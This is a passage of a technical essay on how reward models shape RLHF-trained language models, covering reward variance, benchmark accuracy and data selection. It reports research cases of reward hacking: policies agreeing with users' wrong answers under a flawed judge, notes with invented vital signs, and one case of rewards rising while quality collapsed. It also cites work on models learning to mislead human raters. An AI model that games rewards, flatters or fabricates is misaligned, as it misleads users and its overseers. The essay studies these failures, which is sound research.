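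where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's outputs. Suppose a policy writes three outputs equally often, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Training on these rewards initially raises the true average at a rate of 0.22. Training on rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which rank the outputs identically, raises it 100 times more slowly.

Developers usually normalise a reward model's scores over a broad set of outputs, which would undo the effect of multiplying small rewards by 100. Even after normalisation, the reward model may separate those outputs widely while giving nearly equal scores to everything the current policy is likely to write. The relevant quantity is therefore the variance of the reward over the policy's own outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to this variance raised to the power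 −1/3, whatever the reward model's accuracy. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because the same reward model can have a high variance for one language model and a low variance for another.

The paper tests this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy and six reward models normalised to the same scale. It uses scores from ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, as the true reward. Five of the reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and other models' outputs. The sixth is ArmoRM with the gaps between its scores compressed, so its accuracy is 100% but its variance is low. The table shows how each property correlated with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

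| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' outputs | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.94 |

The negative correlations depend heavily on the compressed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, and six models are too few to estimate them precisely. More surprisingly, for the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, ArmoRM, because the learned model separated the policy's outputs more widely. Over longer training, the gains from the learned models levelled off sooner, and in some runs the true reward began to fall. Training on the more accurate models also produced more true reward for a given amount of divergence. Accuracy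 therefore matters more the longer training continues.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy penalises every misordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of gradient analysis to classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial.

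An error is usually harmless if the reward model gives a poor output the wrong score but still scores it below the average for the policy's outputs, because training makes that output less likely anyway. For example, the reward model may rank two bad outputs in the wrong order, but the policy will soon produce neither of them.

Errors can be beneficial because the gradient depends on an output's probability as well as its reward. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.80. By the formula above, the mediocre output's parameter grows at a rate of 0.16 and the best output's at 0.018. The policy comes to produce the mediocre output almost every time, and the average rises to nearly 0.8. The best output is then very rare and only slightly above average,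 so training stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output scores above average, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

They found a practical case in tasks with two requirements, such as starting a reply with a verb and meeting some other rule. When a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, already met one requirement much more often than the other, giving half marks for each sometimes taught it only the easier one. Giving marks only for meeting both taught it both, even though this reward is less informative. When the two requirements were about equally hard at first, either scheme tended to work.

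Shang and colleagues also class errors on very improbable outputs as benign, which seems to contradict the example of the disasters, but the two results assume different lengths of training. The proof that rare errors are benign covers a fixed training time, and the errors must be exponentially rarer as that time increases. The table of disasters assumes that training continues until the policy is the best one for the fitted reward. Suppose there is no penalty and the policy chooses between a good output that scores 0 and a disaster that scores 1, which it initially writes 1% of the time. By the gradient formula, the disaster takes almost as long to go from 1% to 2% as it then takes to go from 2% to 50%, so a developer who stopped halfway through that time would conclude that the error was harmless.

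They derive a harm-aware accuracy from this analysis. Each test item has a preferred output and one or more rejected outputs. In ordinary accuracy, an item counts as correct if the reward model scores the preferred output above all the rejected ones. In harm-aware accuracy, it also counts as correct if every rejected output scores below the average for the policy's outputs. Harm-aware accuracy therefore has to be calculated separately for each policy, using a sample of its outputs. A weakness is that an item can count as correct even when the reward model scores an excellent output too low, which is a serious mistake if training ought to find that output.

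They tested the measure by training four language models of one to three billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward models would produce the largest gains. But the rank correlations were below 0.4 for every measure, and some were negative. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help. Even a measure designed around the training algorithm seems to miss most of what determines the result, perhaps because it still uses only the ranking of outputs, not the size of the differences between them.

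### Choosing which outputs to compare

A reward model is reliable only near its training data, so developers can try to collect better data. One common method is to draw $n$ outputs from a language model, ask a judge to pick the best, and pair it with another output from the same set. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs.

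The mathematics is simplest if the rejected output is a separate random draw. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of how much more often an output appears as the chosen one than as the rejected one. For an output that is better than a share $u$ of the language model's outputs, with many possible outputs and no ties, this is

$$r(u)=\log n+(n-1)\log u$$

The order is always correct, because $r$ increases with $u$, but the gaps depend on $n$. With $n=2$, an output that beats 99% of the others has a reward 0.10 higher than one that beats 90%, and in pairs containing both, the better one is the chosen output only 52% of the time. With $n=16$, the gap is 1.43 and the better one is chosen 81% of the time. A larger $n$ therefore makes differences among the best outputs much easier to learn, and best-of-n selection uses these differences most.

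Going from 2 to 16 also multiplies every reward gap by 15 without any change in preferences, so a developer training a policy would have to adjust $\beta$ to match.

When $n$ is large, nearly every comparison includes an output from the top of the range. Few pairs compare two middling outputs, so the model learns their order slowly. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $n$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating outputs uses the most resources. In practice, the rejected output comes from the same $n$ draws, so it is never better than the chosen one. This makes the formula approximate, though it becomes more accurate as $n$ grows.

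Active learning picks each comparison in light of the previous answers. In classical designs, the next comparison is the pair whose estimated utility difference has the widest margin of error. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels on pairs whose order is already known. If one pair's difference lies between 0.5 and 3 and another's lies between −0.2 and 0.4, the next label should go to the second pair, because its range is narrower but includes zero, so its order is still unknown. They prove that a method built on this idea needs close to the smallest possible number of labels to order every pair correctly, and in their experiments it improved both accuracy and best-of-n selection.

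Ordering every pair correctly is demanding, though, and isn't quite the developer's goal. Near-ties take the most labels, but misordering one lowers quality only slightly. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should do more than pick a winner. They are right when the model is used to train a policy, but a developer who only wants the best of several outputs would do better with the related designs that statisticians use to identify a single best option.

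All of these methods choose among existing outputs. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) states that if the pool of outputs lacks a feature the best policy would use, no way of allocating labels can recover that feature's value.

### New labels where training will lead

The usual way to extend the pool is to train the policy for a while, ask raters to compare its new outputs, refit the reward model and repeat. This corrects errors once the policy has begun to exploit them, but every round requires new labels and another training run.

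Dandapanthula and colleagues propose correcting the reward model before the final policy can exploit it. They train a temporary policy on the current reward model, label a sample of its outputs, use the labels to correct the reward model, and then train the final policy from the original starting point. They choose which outputs to label by envelope sampling, which picks rarer outputs more often than the temporary policy writes them. Of all ways to choose the outputs, envelope sampling gives the lowest worst-case value of the coverage factor $C$, provided that the true reward and the corrected reward both lie within a set distance of the current reward model's.

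The gain is easiest to see if we extend the disaster example to $K$ kinds of disaster, where labelling one kind gives no information about the others. Finding every kind by labelling the starting policy's outputs takes on the order of $(K/\varepsilon)\log K$ labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of those outputs that are disasters. Envelope sampling takes on the order of $K\log K$, about a hundred times fewer if $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

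They tested the method on trivia questions in which the user said they believed a wrong answer. The language model, choosing between the correct answer and the user's, was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimising against the flawed reward model, an AI judge instructed to reward agreement, raised the error rate to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the language model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because nearly all the labels went to correct answers. After 256 labels chosen by envelope sampling, the error rate was 2.1%.

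In a more realistic test, a language model wrote notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge scored the notes for completeness and overrated those with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. Of the original model's notes, 1.6% contained three or more inventions. The researchers labelled eight notes, had another model use the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions, and then trained with the revised judge.

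| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The original model's notes seldom contained the fault, so eight of them gave little warning of it. Envelope sampling prevented the damage but improved quality by only 0.007 over no training. GPT-5.6 Terra, not physicians, rated the quality, so the table would not show any fault that both Terra and the judge overlook.

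The method also requires the developer to assume how far the true reward might be from the current one, even though it is meant to discover where they differ. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption typically can't be verified. If the developer's guess is too small, the temporary policy and its reweighted outputs may still miss the replies on which the reward model is most wrong.

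## Whether benchmark accuracy forecasts results after training

The most reliable way to evaluate a reward model is to train a language model with it and judge the result, but this is slow and expensive. Developers therefore compare reward models on benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts and replies labeled to show which reply is better. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark that became the most widely used, pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected reply. Its prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety.

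In a 2023 paper, *The Alignment Ceiling*, Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra call the danger of relying on such scores "objective mismatch". A reward model learns to predict preferences, the policy learns to earn a high reward, and developers judge the finished policy by a third measure, such as a maths test or users' votes. A better result at one stage may not lead to a better result at the next. Several teams have since tested how often it does by using each of a set of reward models to select replies or train a policy, then correlating the results with the models' benchmark scores. The correlations they report for accuracy range from below zero to almost 0.9.

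### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

A clean test requires knowing the true quality of every reply, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, treated a reward model's scores as the true quality. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gives 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the substitute's accuracy on RewardBench. They then optimised a policy for the substitute and measured how much true reward the policy gained, as a fraction of the gain from optimising for the true reward.

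The correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.64 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. This relationship is strong enough to be useful, although Wen and colleagues call it weak. Their rank correlations imply that the more accurate of two substitutes gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% of the time with PPO.

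Still, substitutes with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. For each of ten true rewards, Wen and colleagues ranked the policies and noted the rank of the one trained with the most accurate substitute. With PPO, the reciprocal of that rank averaged 0.52, so the most accurate substitute produced the best policy for at most four of the ten true rewards.

Some of the scatter comes from errors that don't behave like independent normal noise. When the model trained on unaltered labels was used as the true reward, optimising for a substitute hardly ever lowered true reward. When the model trained with 15% of labels reversed was used instead, true reward eventually fell for nearly every substitute, including some as accurate as those in the first case.

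Reversing labels at random is a mild way to damage a reward model. Real reward models also differ in their base models, training prompts and systematic biases, such as scoring long replies too highly. Accuracy could predict results after training less well when reward models differ in all these ways.

### Good selectors that train poorly

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested real reward models on a much larger scale. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts come with one correct reply and three incorrect ones. A reward model must score the correct reply highest, so guessing on these prompts earns 25%. For best-of-n selection, a small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote sixteen replies to each prompt from seven standard tests, mostly of maths, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. Each of 113 reward models then picked one reply per prompt. The correlation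 between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test result of its picks was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues chose a weak language model to write the replies. When they tried stronger ones, too many of the sixteen replies were correct for the choice of reward model to matter much. The high correlation therefore applies to cases where selection can greatly improve the output.

They also used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, and averaged the results over nine tests. Before PPO, the SFT model scored 54.1.

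| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Result of best-of-16 | Result of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

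The three reward models built on Llama have the highest benchmark scores and select the best replies, but policies trained with them improve by at most 2.3 points. All nine reward models in the top row improve the policy by more than 5 points, including one that scores only 49.8 on the benchmark.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model. Among the nine in the top row it is about −0.25, though their PPO results are too close together for the sign to be meaningful. The benchmark can thus identify a reward model that will ruin training, but it can't rank the decent ones. For best-of-16 selection, by contrast, the correlation without the worst reward model is 0.87.

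Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run, over several training settings. This hides any decline late in training, so it probably makes the nine models look more alike than they would in practice. A developer who cannot test every checkpoint might see larger differences.

It is less clear why a reward model should share the policy's origins. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank replies from their own base model a little higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model may therefore be less reliable on the replies that a Tulu policy writes as it changes during training, but they did not test this explanation. Switching benchmarks doesn't help, because scores on four other benchmark measures correlated with RewardBench 2 at 0.89 or more across the same 17 reward models and showed the same gap between selection and training.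 Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

### Human votes on the trained models

Standard tests of maths and coding don't measure how much people like a model's replies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of replies that Chatbot Arena users had voted on. The other contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 replies that a program can mark as correct or incorrect.

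Frick and colleagues chose nine reward models with high RewardBench scores. Each one scored sixteen replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring reply to each prompt with a randomly chosen one and used the pairs as training data for DPO. They then put the nine resulting language models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which reply.

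Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of how the trained models ranked, and Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and the results. Some more elaborate measures did much worse. For example, a reward model's ability to rank the 20 language models in the data by popularity had almost no correlation with the results, perhaps because averaging over many replies hides the individual mistakes that affect training.

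RewardBench scores correlated negatively with results after training. Frick and colleagues had picked reward models from near the top of that benchmark, so the correlation suggests that differences near the top had stopped being informative. It does not mean that a high RewardBench score is a bad sign in general. Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had tuned their reward models to RewardBench.

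The differences between the trained models were modest. Their leaderboard scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, a gap at which users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The untrained model scored 1178, so training with four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. One of those four was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine.

A correlation based on nine models can also depend heavily on one of them. For replies that a program can mark, the average accuracies and leaderboard scores that Frick and colleagues list have a correlation of 0.60, which falls to 0.33 without the top model, Athene-RM-70B.

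In Frick and colleagues' design, accuracy on human votes also had a good chance of predicting results after training, because the test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Their result agrees with the table above, in which reward models trained on the policy's own prompts did better than those trained on different prompts.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 49 kinds of real-world request with both pairwise and best-of-n tests, and also finds a positive correlation with the results of alignment. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) scores reward models separately on several dimensions of preference. It compares ten reward models, made by training two Llama models on five amounts of data, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons. After PPO, the correlation between the benchmark score and the policy's win rate was above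 0.8 on every dimension. But this is an easier test than choosing between reward models from different developers. An eightfold increase in data probably improves a reward model in most respects at once, so almost any reasonable measure would correlate with the results.

### Test sets that predict better

Developers can design their own test set, and Wen and colleagues tried several ways to make accuracy more informative.

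They first replaced RewardBench's replies, which come from many models, with replies from the language model being optimised. The rank correlation between accuracy and results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, and fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n selection. We might have expected a clear gain, since training depends on how the reward model scores the language model's own replies.

The quality of the test replies mattered more. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the test paired a very good reply with a middling one. This makes sense because the policy soon stops writing poor replies. For best-of-n selection, accuracy was most predictive on pairs of middling and poor replies. This is more surprising because selection depends mostly on the highest scores. Nobody has yet shown that the best-of-n result holds outside this experiment.

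Test prompts should resemble the prompts the policy will be used on. With best-of-n selection, accuracy on coding prompts had a correlation of 0.72 with coding results but only 0.24 with maths results. Matching the category helped less consistently with PPO, where accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with maths results. Rewording the test prompts without changing their meaning had little effect on the correlation for best-of-n selection but steadily weakened it for PPO.

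Using five replies per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n selection and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the total number of replies was fixed, more replies per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. When the number of human comparisons was fixed instead, this advantage shrank for best-of-n selection and mostly disappeared for PPO. A measure of calibration barely predicted the results, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n selection and 0.06 for PPO.

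Frick and colleagues also divided the human votes into categories such as coding, maths and hard prompts. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the results better than its average accuracy or its accuracy in its best category, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This may be because a policy trained on many kinds of prompt can exploit any category in which the reward model readily gives high scores to poor answers. But the comparison again uses only nine reward models, and trying many ways to combine the categories makes it easier to find a high correlation by chance.

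### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better language models than highly accurate ones. They trained reward models to judge whether answers to ambiguous factual questions were relevant, factual and complete. By training some for a few steps and others for thousands, they obtained accuracies from 49% to 69% on relevance, 64% to 77% on factuality and 44% to 70% on completeness. They used these reward models to train three T5 language models with PPO. On each of the three criteria, the best language model came from a moderately accurate reward model.

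Three other reward models scored the policies, one for each quality. Their accuracies were 69.6% on relevance, 77.8% on factuality and 70.9% on completeness, each less than one percentage point above the best reward model being tested. If a scoring model ranks a policy higher than the most accurate tested model would, we have little reason to trust the higher ranking. People did not rate the answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the answers were better or only scored higher with these models.

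Chen and colleagues' finding could also occur even if higher accuracy generally helps, because the most accurate reward model is only one of many, and any of the others could produce the best policy by luck. In Wen and colleagues' PPO experiments, accuracy and results were positively correlated, yet the most accurate reward model produced the best policy at most 40% of the time. To show that extra accuracy does harm, Chen and colleagues would need to show that policies get reliably worse above some level of accuracy, preferably over repeated training runs.

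Training a reward model for longer changes its accuracy, but it often also spreads its scores further apart, and a wider spread has the same effect as weakening the divergence penalty. Chen and colleagues stopped PPO whenever the policy moved too far from its starting point, so a reward model with a wider spread of scores could have caused PPO to stop sooner. Rescaling all the reward models' scores to the same spread would have tested this.

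The researchers' explanation is that very accurate reward models overfit, while moderately accurate ones give more suitable rewards. But the rewards that worked best followed no common pattern.

| Quality | Average reward | Variability of reward | Divergence from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Factuality | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Completeness | Lower | Higher | Higher |

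Each row compares the best-performing reward model with the most accurate one, for the smallest T5 model. Chen and colleagues give a different reason why each combination suits its task, but explanations made after the fact could fit almost any result. Malik and colleagues' experiments are also evidence against overfitting as a general explanation, because several of the reward models that produced good policies had been trained for two or three passes over their data.

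The experiment supports the conclusion that the most accurate reward model is not always the best choice. It gives developers no reason to prefer a less accurate reward model when accuracy is all they know about it.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing between two replies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reasoning predicts training results much better than the models' choices do.

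In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and gives its advice as a list, while the other lectures the user on the biology of anxiety. A reward model correctly scores the sympathetic reply higher, but only because its list is easy to scan. A policy trained on such scores might learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, write a reference explanation for each pair in three benchmarks and check whether a reward model's reasoning matched it. Their fidelity score is the share of pairs on which a reward model gives the right verdict and matching reasoning. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, with PPO and averaged its results over eight tests of maths, science, coding, following instructions and conversation.

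Two of the reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 74.7% and 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasoning that did not match the reference, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B kept earning higher rewards as its test results collapsed.

Lai and colleagues appear to have calculated their correlations from seven reward models, including RRM-32B. The table shows how the correlations change when RRM-32B is left out.

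| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity predicts results after training better than accuracy does on every benchmark, but most of its advantage comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Accuracy looks almost useless as a predictor when RRM-32B is included and fairly good when it is excluded. RRM-32B still matters because it has ordinary accuracy but ruins the policy, which is exactly the kind of failure developers want a test to detect. But a single failure can't show how often low fidelity would warn of such cases.

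Four of the other six reward models allow a better-controlled comparison. Lai and colleagues trained two of them to give correct verdicts and two to give both correct verdicts and matching reasoning, starting each pair from the same two Qwen models. Adding the reasoning requirement barely changed the smaller model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 (72.9% to 73.1%), but it raised fidelity from 40.4% to 47.8% and the policy's average result from 57.6 to 59.7. For the larger model, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.3%, fidelity from 40.1% to 54.0%, and the policy's average result from 59.4 to 61.7.

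Smaller differences in fidelity predicted policy quality less well. Training the larger Qwen model only to give correct verdicts lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 by 4.4 points, but the resulting policy was 0.3 points better than the one trained with the original Qwen model. The same training raised the smaller model's fidelity by 0.9 points, but the resulting policy was 0.5 points worse.

Fidelity also depends on which reasons Gemini 3 Pro includes in its reference, and a reward model loses credit for a valid reason that the reference leaves out. Lai and colleagues found good agreement between Gemini's checks and human checks on 53 examples, but this shows only that Gemini can recognise a match with its own reference. A reward model's written reasoning also may not be what determined its verdict.

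### Why the correlations differ

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model prefers the reply that meets a particular user's needs when both replies are good in general. The researchers used six reward models to select from sixteen replies by a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and to train it with PPO. A larger Qwen model judged the results against a list of what each user wanted. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and judged quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO, but six reward models are too few for these figures to establish much.

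Ma and colleagues describe accuracy on their benchmark as a faithful predictor, mainly because it ranks the best reward model first and does better than two earlier benchmarks. But the least accurate of the six reward models, averaging about 54%, came second on both outcomes. The rank correlations are poor with that model included, but would be 0.70 and 0.90 without it.

The training results were also unstable. The policy trained with one Skywork reward model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but only 0.04 on arts and 0.02 on society, while the untrained model scored between 0.12 and 0.15 on all three. Ma and colleagues used no divergence penalty, which makes this kind of collapse more likely. With training this unstable, another run with the same reward models might well produce a different ranking.

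The next table gives a rough 95% range for each correlation, calculated as if the reward models were independent draws from a normal population. But many share a base model or training data, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

| Study | Reward models | Method | Who or what judged the outputs | Correlation with accuracy | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven standard tests | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
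| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine standard tests | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | 7 | PPO | Eight standard tests | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | An AI judge | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The table omits the correlations that Wen and colleagues measured with a reward model as the judge, because their 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models. Of the results in the table, only the one for best-of-16 selection is precise. The four ranges for trained policies overlap widely, so those studies may not disagree.

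A narrow range of accuracy also lowers the correlation, even if accuracy matters just as much. Suppose that results rise in a straight line with accuracy, plus some unrelated variation, and that the correlation over a broad set of reward models is $r$. If a researcher studies only a subset whose accuracies have $k$ times the original standard deviation, the correlation becomes

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}$$

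because the part of the variation that accuracy explains shrinks while the rest stays the same. With $r$ at 0.87 and $k$ at one quarter, $r_k$ is only 0.40. The seven reward models in the HelpSteer3 comparison had accuracies between 72.9% and 76.3%, so a low correlation there is compatible with a strong effect of accuracy over a wider range. Conversely, adding a few deliberately bad reward models raises the correlation, as it did in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment.

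Random mistakes by an AI judge lower the correlation. If the judge and the reward models share a bias, such as a preference for long replies, their agreement may raise it even if the replies get no better.

Benchmark accuracy would probably correlate differently with the results of best-of-n selection than with those of policy training, even with the same judge and a thousand reward models. Training changes the replies being scored, and its results also depend on two properties of the reward that a pairwise benchmark doesn't measure. These are the reward's scale and, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found, its variance.

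### What to infer from an accuracy gap

A three-point accuracy gap between two reward models may be due to chance, so a developer should check this before relying on it. Suppose the test has 1,000 pairs, and on 20% of them one reward model is right and the other wrong. The margin of error on the gap is then about 2.8 points. With 16,000 pairs, as in Frick and colleagues' human votes, it is about 0.7 points at the same rate of disagreement. Separately, label noise makes the measured gap smaller than the true one.

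If the gap is real, a correlation from a suitable study can turn it into a probability. Suppose that accuracy and results are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and that two reward models differ in accuracy by $g$ standard deviations. The chance that the more accurate one gives the better result is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,g}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

The expected difference in results is $rg$ standard deviations, and the square root is the standard deviation of the part that accuracy doesn't explain.

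| Accuracy gap, in standard deviations | Best-of-16, $r=0.87$ | PPO, $r=0.64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 89% | 72% |
| 2 | 99% | 88% |

The standard deviation and the correlation have to come from the same set of reward models. Among the 17 that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, leaving out the worst one, the standard deviation on RewardBench 2 was about 13 points. With a three-point gap in that set, the higher-scoring reward model would have only about a 62% chance of selecting better replies, compared with 89% for a 13-point gap. The gaps between the top few entries on a leaderboard are usually closer to three points.

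The PPO column comes from Wen and colleagues, whose reward models shared a base model and differed only in label noise, so it probably overstates how well accuracy predicts results for reward models from different developers. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the benchmark scores of nine suitable reward models spanned 19 points but did not predict which would train the better policy. A reward model with a mismatched base model scored higher on the benchmark, yet the policy trained with it did several points worse.

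For best-of-n selection, a gap of ten points or more on prompts like the developer's own is a good reason to choose the more accurate reward model. If the gap is only one or two points, cost and speed are better reasons to choose one model over the other. Selecting replies across different prompts requires a different test, such as the one in *Poolwise*, because pairwise accuracy doesn't measure whether scores share a zero point across prompts.

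A developer choosing a reward model for policy training could use accuracy to rule out clearly bad ones, then prefer those that share the policy's base model and training prompts. If several remain, the developer would learn more from a short training run with each than from measuring accuracy more precisely. The results should be judged by people or by tests that were not used to train the reward models. Each run should include enough updates to show whether quality starts to fall while the reward is still rising, as it did with RRM-32B.

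## Whether the outputs raters prefer are better

So far, we have called a reply good if the rater population's true utility for it is high. This definition works well for product surveys, because respondents could be buyers and have a fair idea of what using the product would be like, and researchers can later check the forecast against sales. But someone comparing two answers to a legal question may not be able to tell which is right. The rater often didn't ask the question, and never learns what happened to the person who followed the advice.

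The normal model of best-of-n selection can be extended to include this gap. Suppose that a reward model's score has correlation $\rho$ with raters' approval, and that approval has correlation $\kappa$ with quality. If the score is related to quality only through approval, its correlation with quality is $\rho\kappa$, and selected quality is

$$\rho\,\kappa\,m_n$$

A test on held-out comparisons can estimate $\rho$ but reveals nothing about $\kappa$.

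In practice, $\kappa$ can be low. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Their verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. A crude automatic score, which checked whether the program passed two easy tests, predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did (0.59 against 0.63). The score therefore had little room to improve on the usual measure, agreement with raters.

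With $\kappa$ at 0.49, using a perfect model of approval to choose among sixteen outputs raises quality by only 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 if approval matched quality perfectly. A model with 75% accuracy raises it by 0.61. Increasing that model's accuracy to 85% would add 0.16, while increasing $\kappa$ to 0.7 instead, perhaps by giving raters more time, would add 0.26. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes a normal distribution and programs either work or don't, but they suggest that improving raters' judgments can raise quality more than predicting those judgments more accurately.

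### Giving survey answers consequences

Stated choices can be misleading even when they are about products. A hypothetical choice has no consequences for respondents, so they may answer carelessly or pick what they think they ought to like. Conjoint researchers try to prevent this with incentive alignment, which makes what respondents receive depend on their answers, as in the smartwatch survey.

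Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, ran an experiment with dinner specials in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. Some diners made hypothetical choices and others made choices with consequences. Models fitted to the choices with consequences were clearly better at predicting choices that had not been used to fit them.

*A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* describes a later method that works similarly to a reward model. It infers from a respondent's answers how they would rank several real products, and bases their reward on that ranking. A respondent who answers carelessly risks receiving something they don't much like. This method also predicted choices substantially better than a hypothetical survey.

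The equivalent for a reward model would be to fit it to a person's choices and have that person use the reply it selects, for example by sending the email or running the program. Raters would then have a reason to read carefully, but they might still lack the knowledge to choose well. Unlike a diner, who knows which dish they would enjoy, a rater who wants a working program may still pick the one with a bug.

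### Swiss ballots and German job applications

A stricter test compares survey answers with what people do when they don't know anyone is studying them. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted in secret. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) checked five survey designs against these votes.

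In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. Each respondent saw ten screens of invented applicants, described by seven attributes that closely matched those on the leaflets, such as age, education and country of origin. For each attribute, they compared its effect on rejections in the survey with its effect in the referendums. They also tested one of the designs on students and staff at a university in Zurich.

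| Survey design | Average error in effects (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with actual votes against applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
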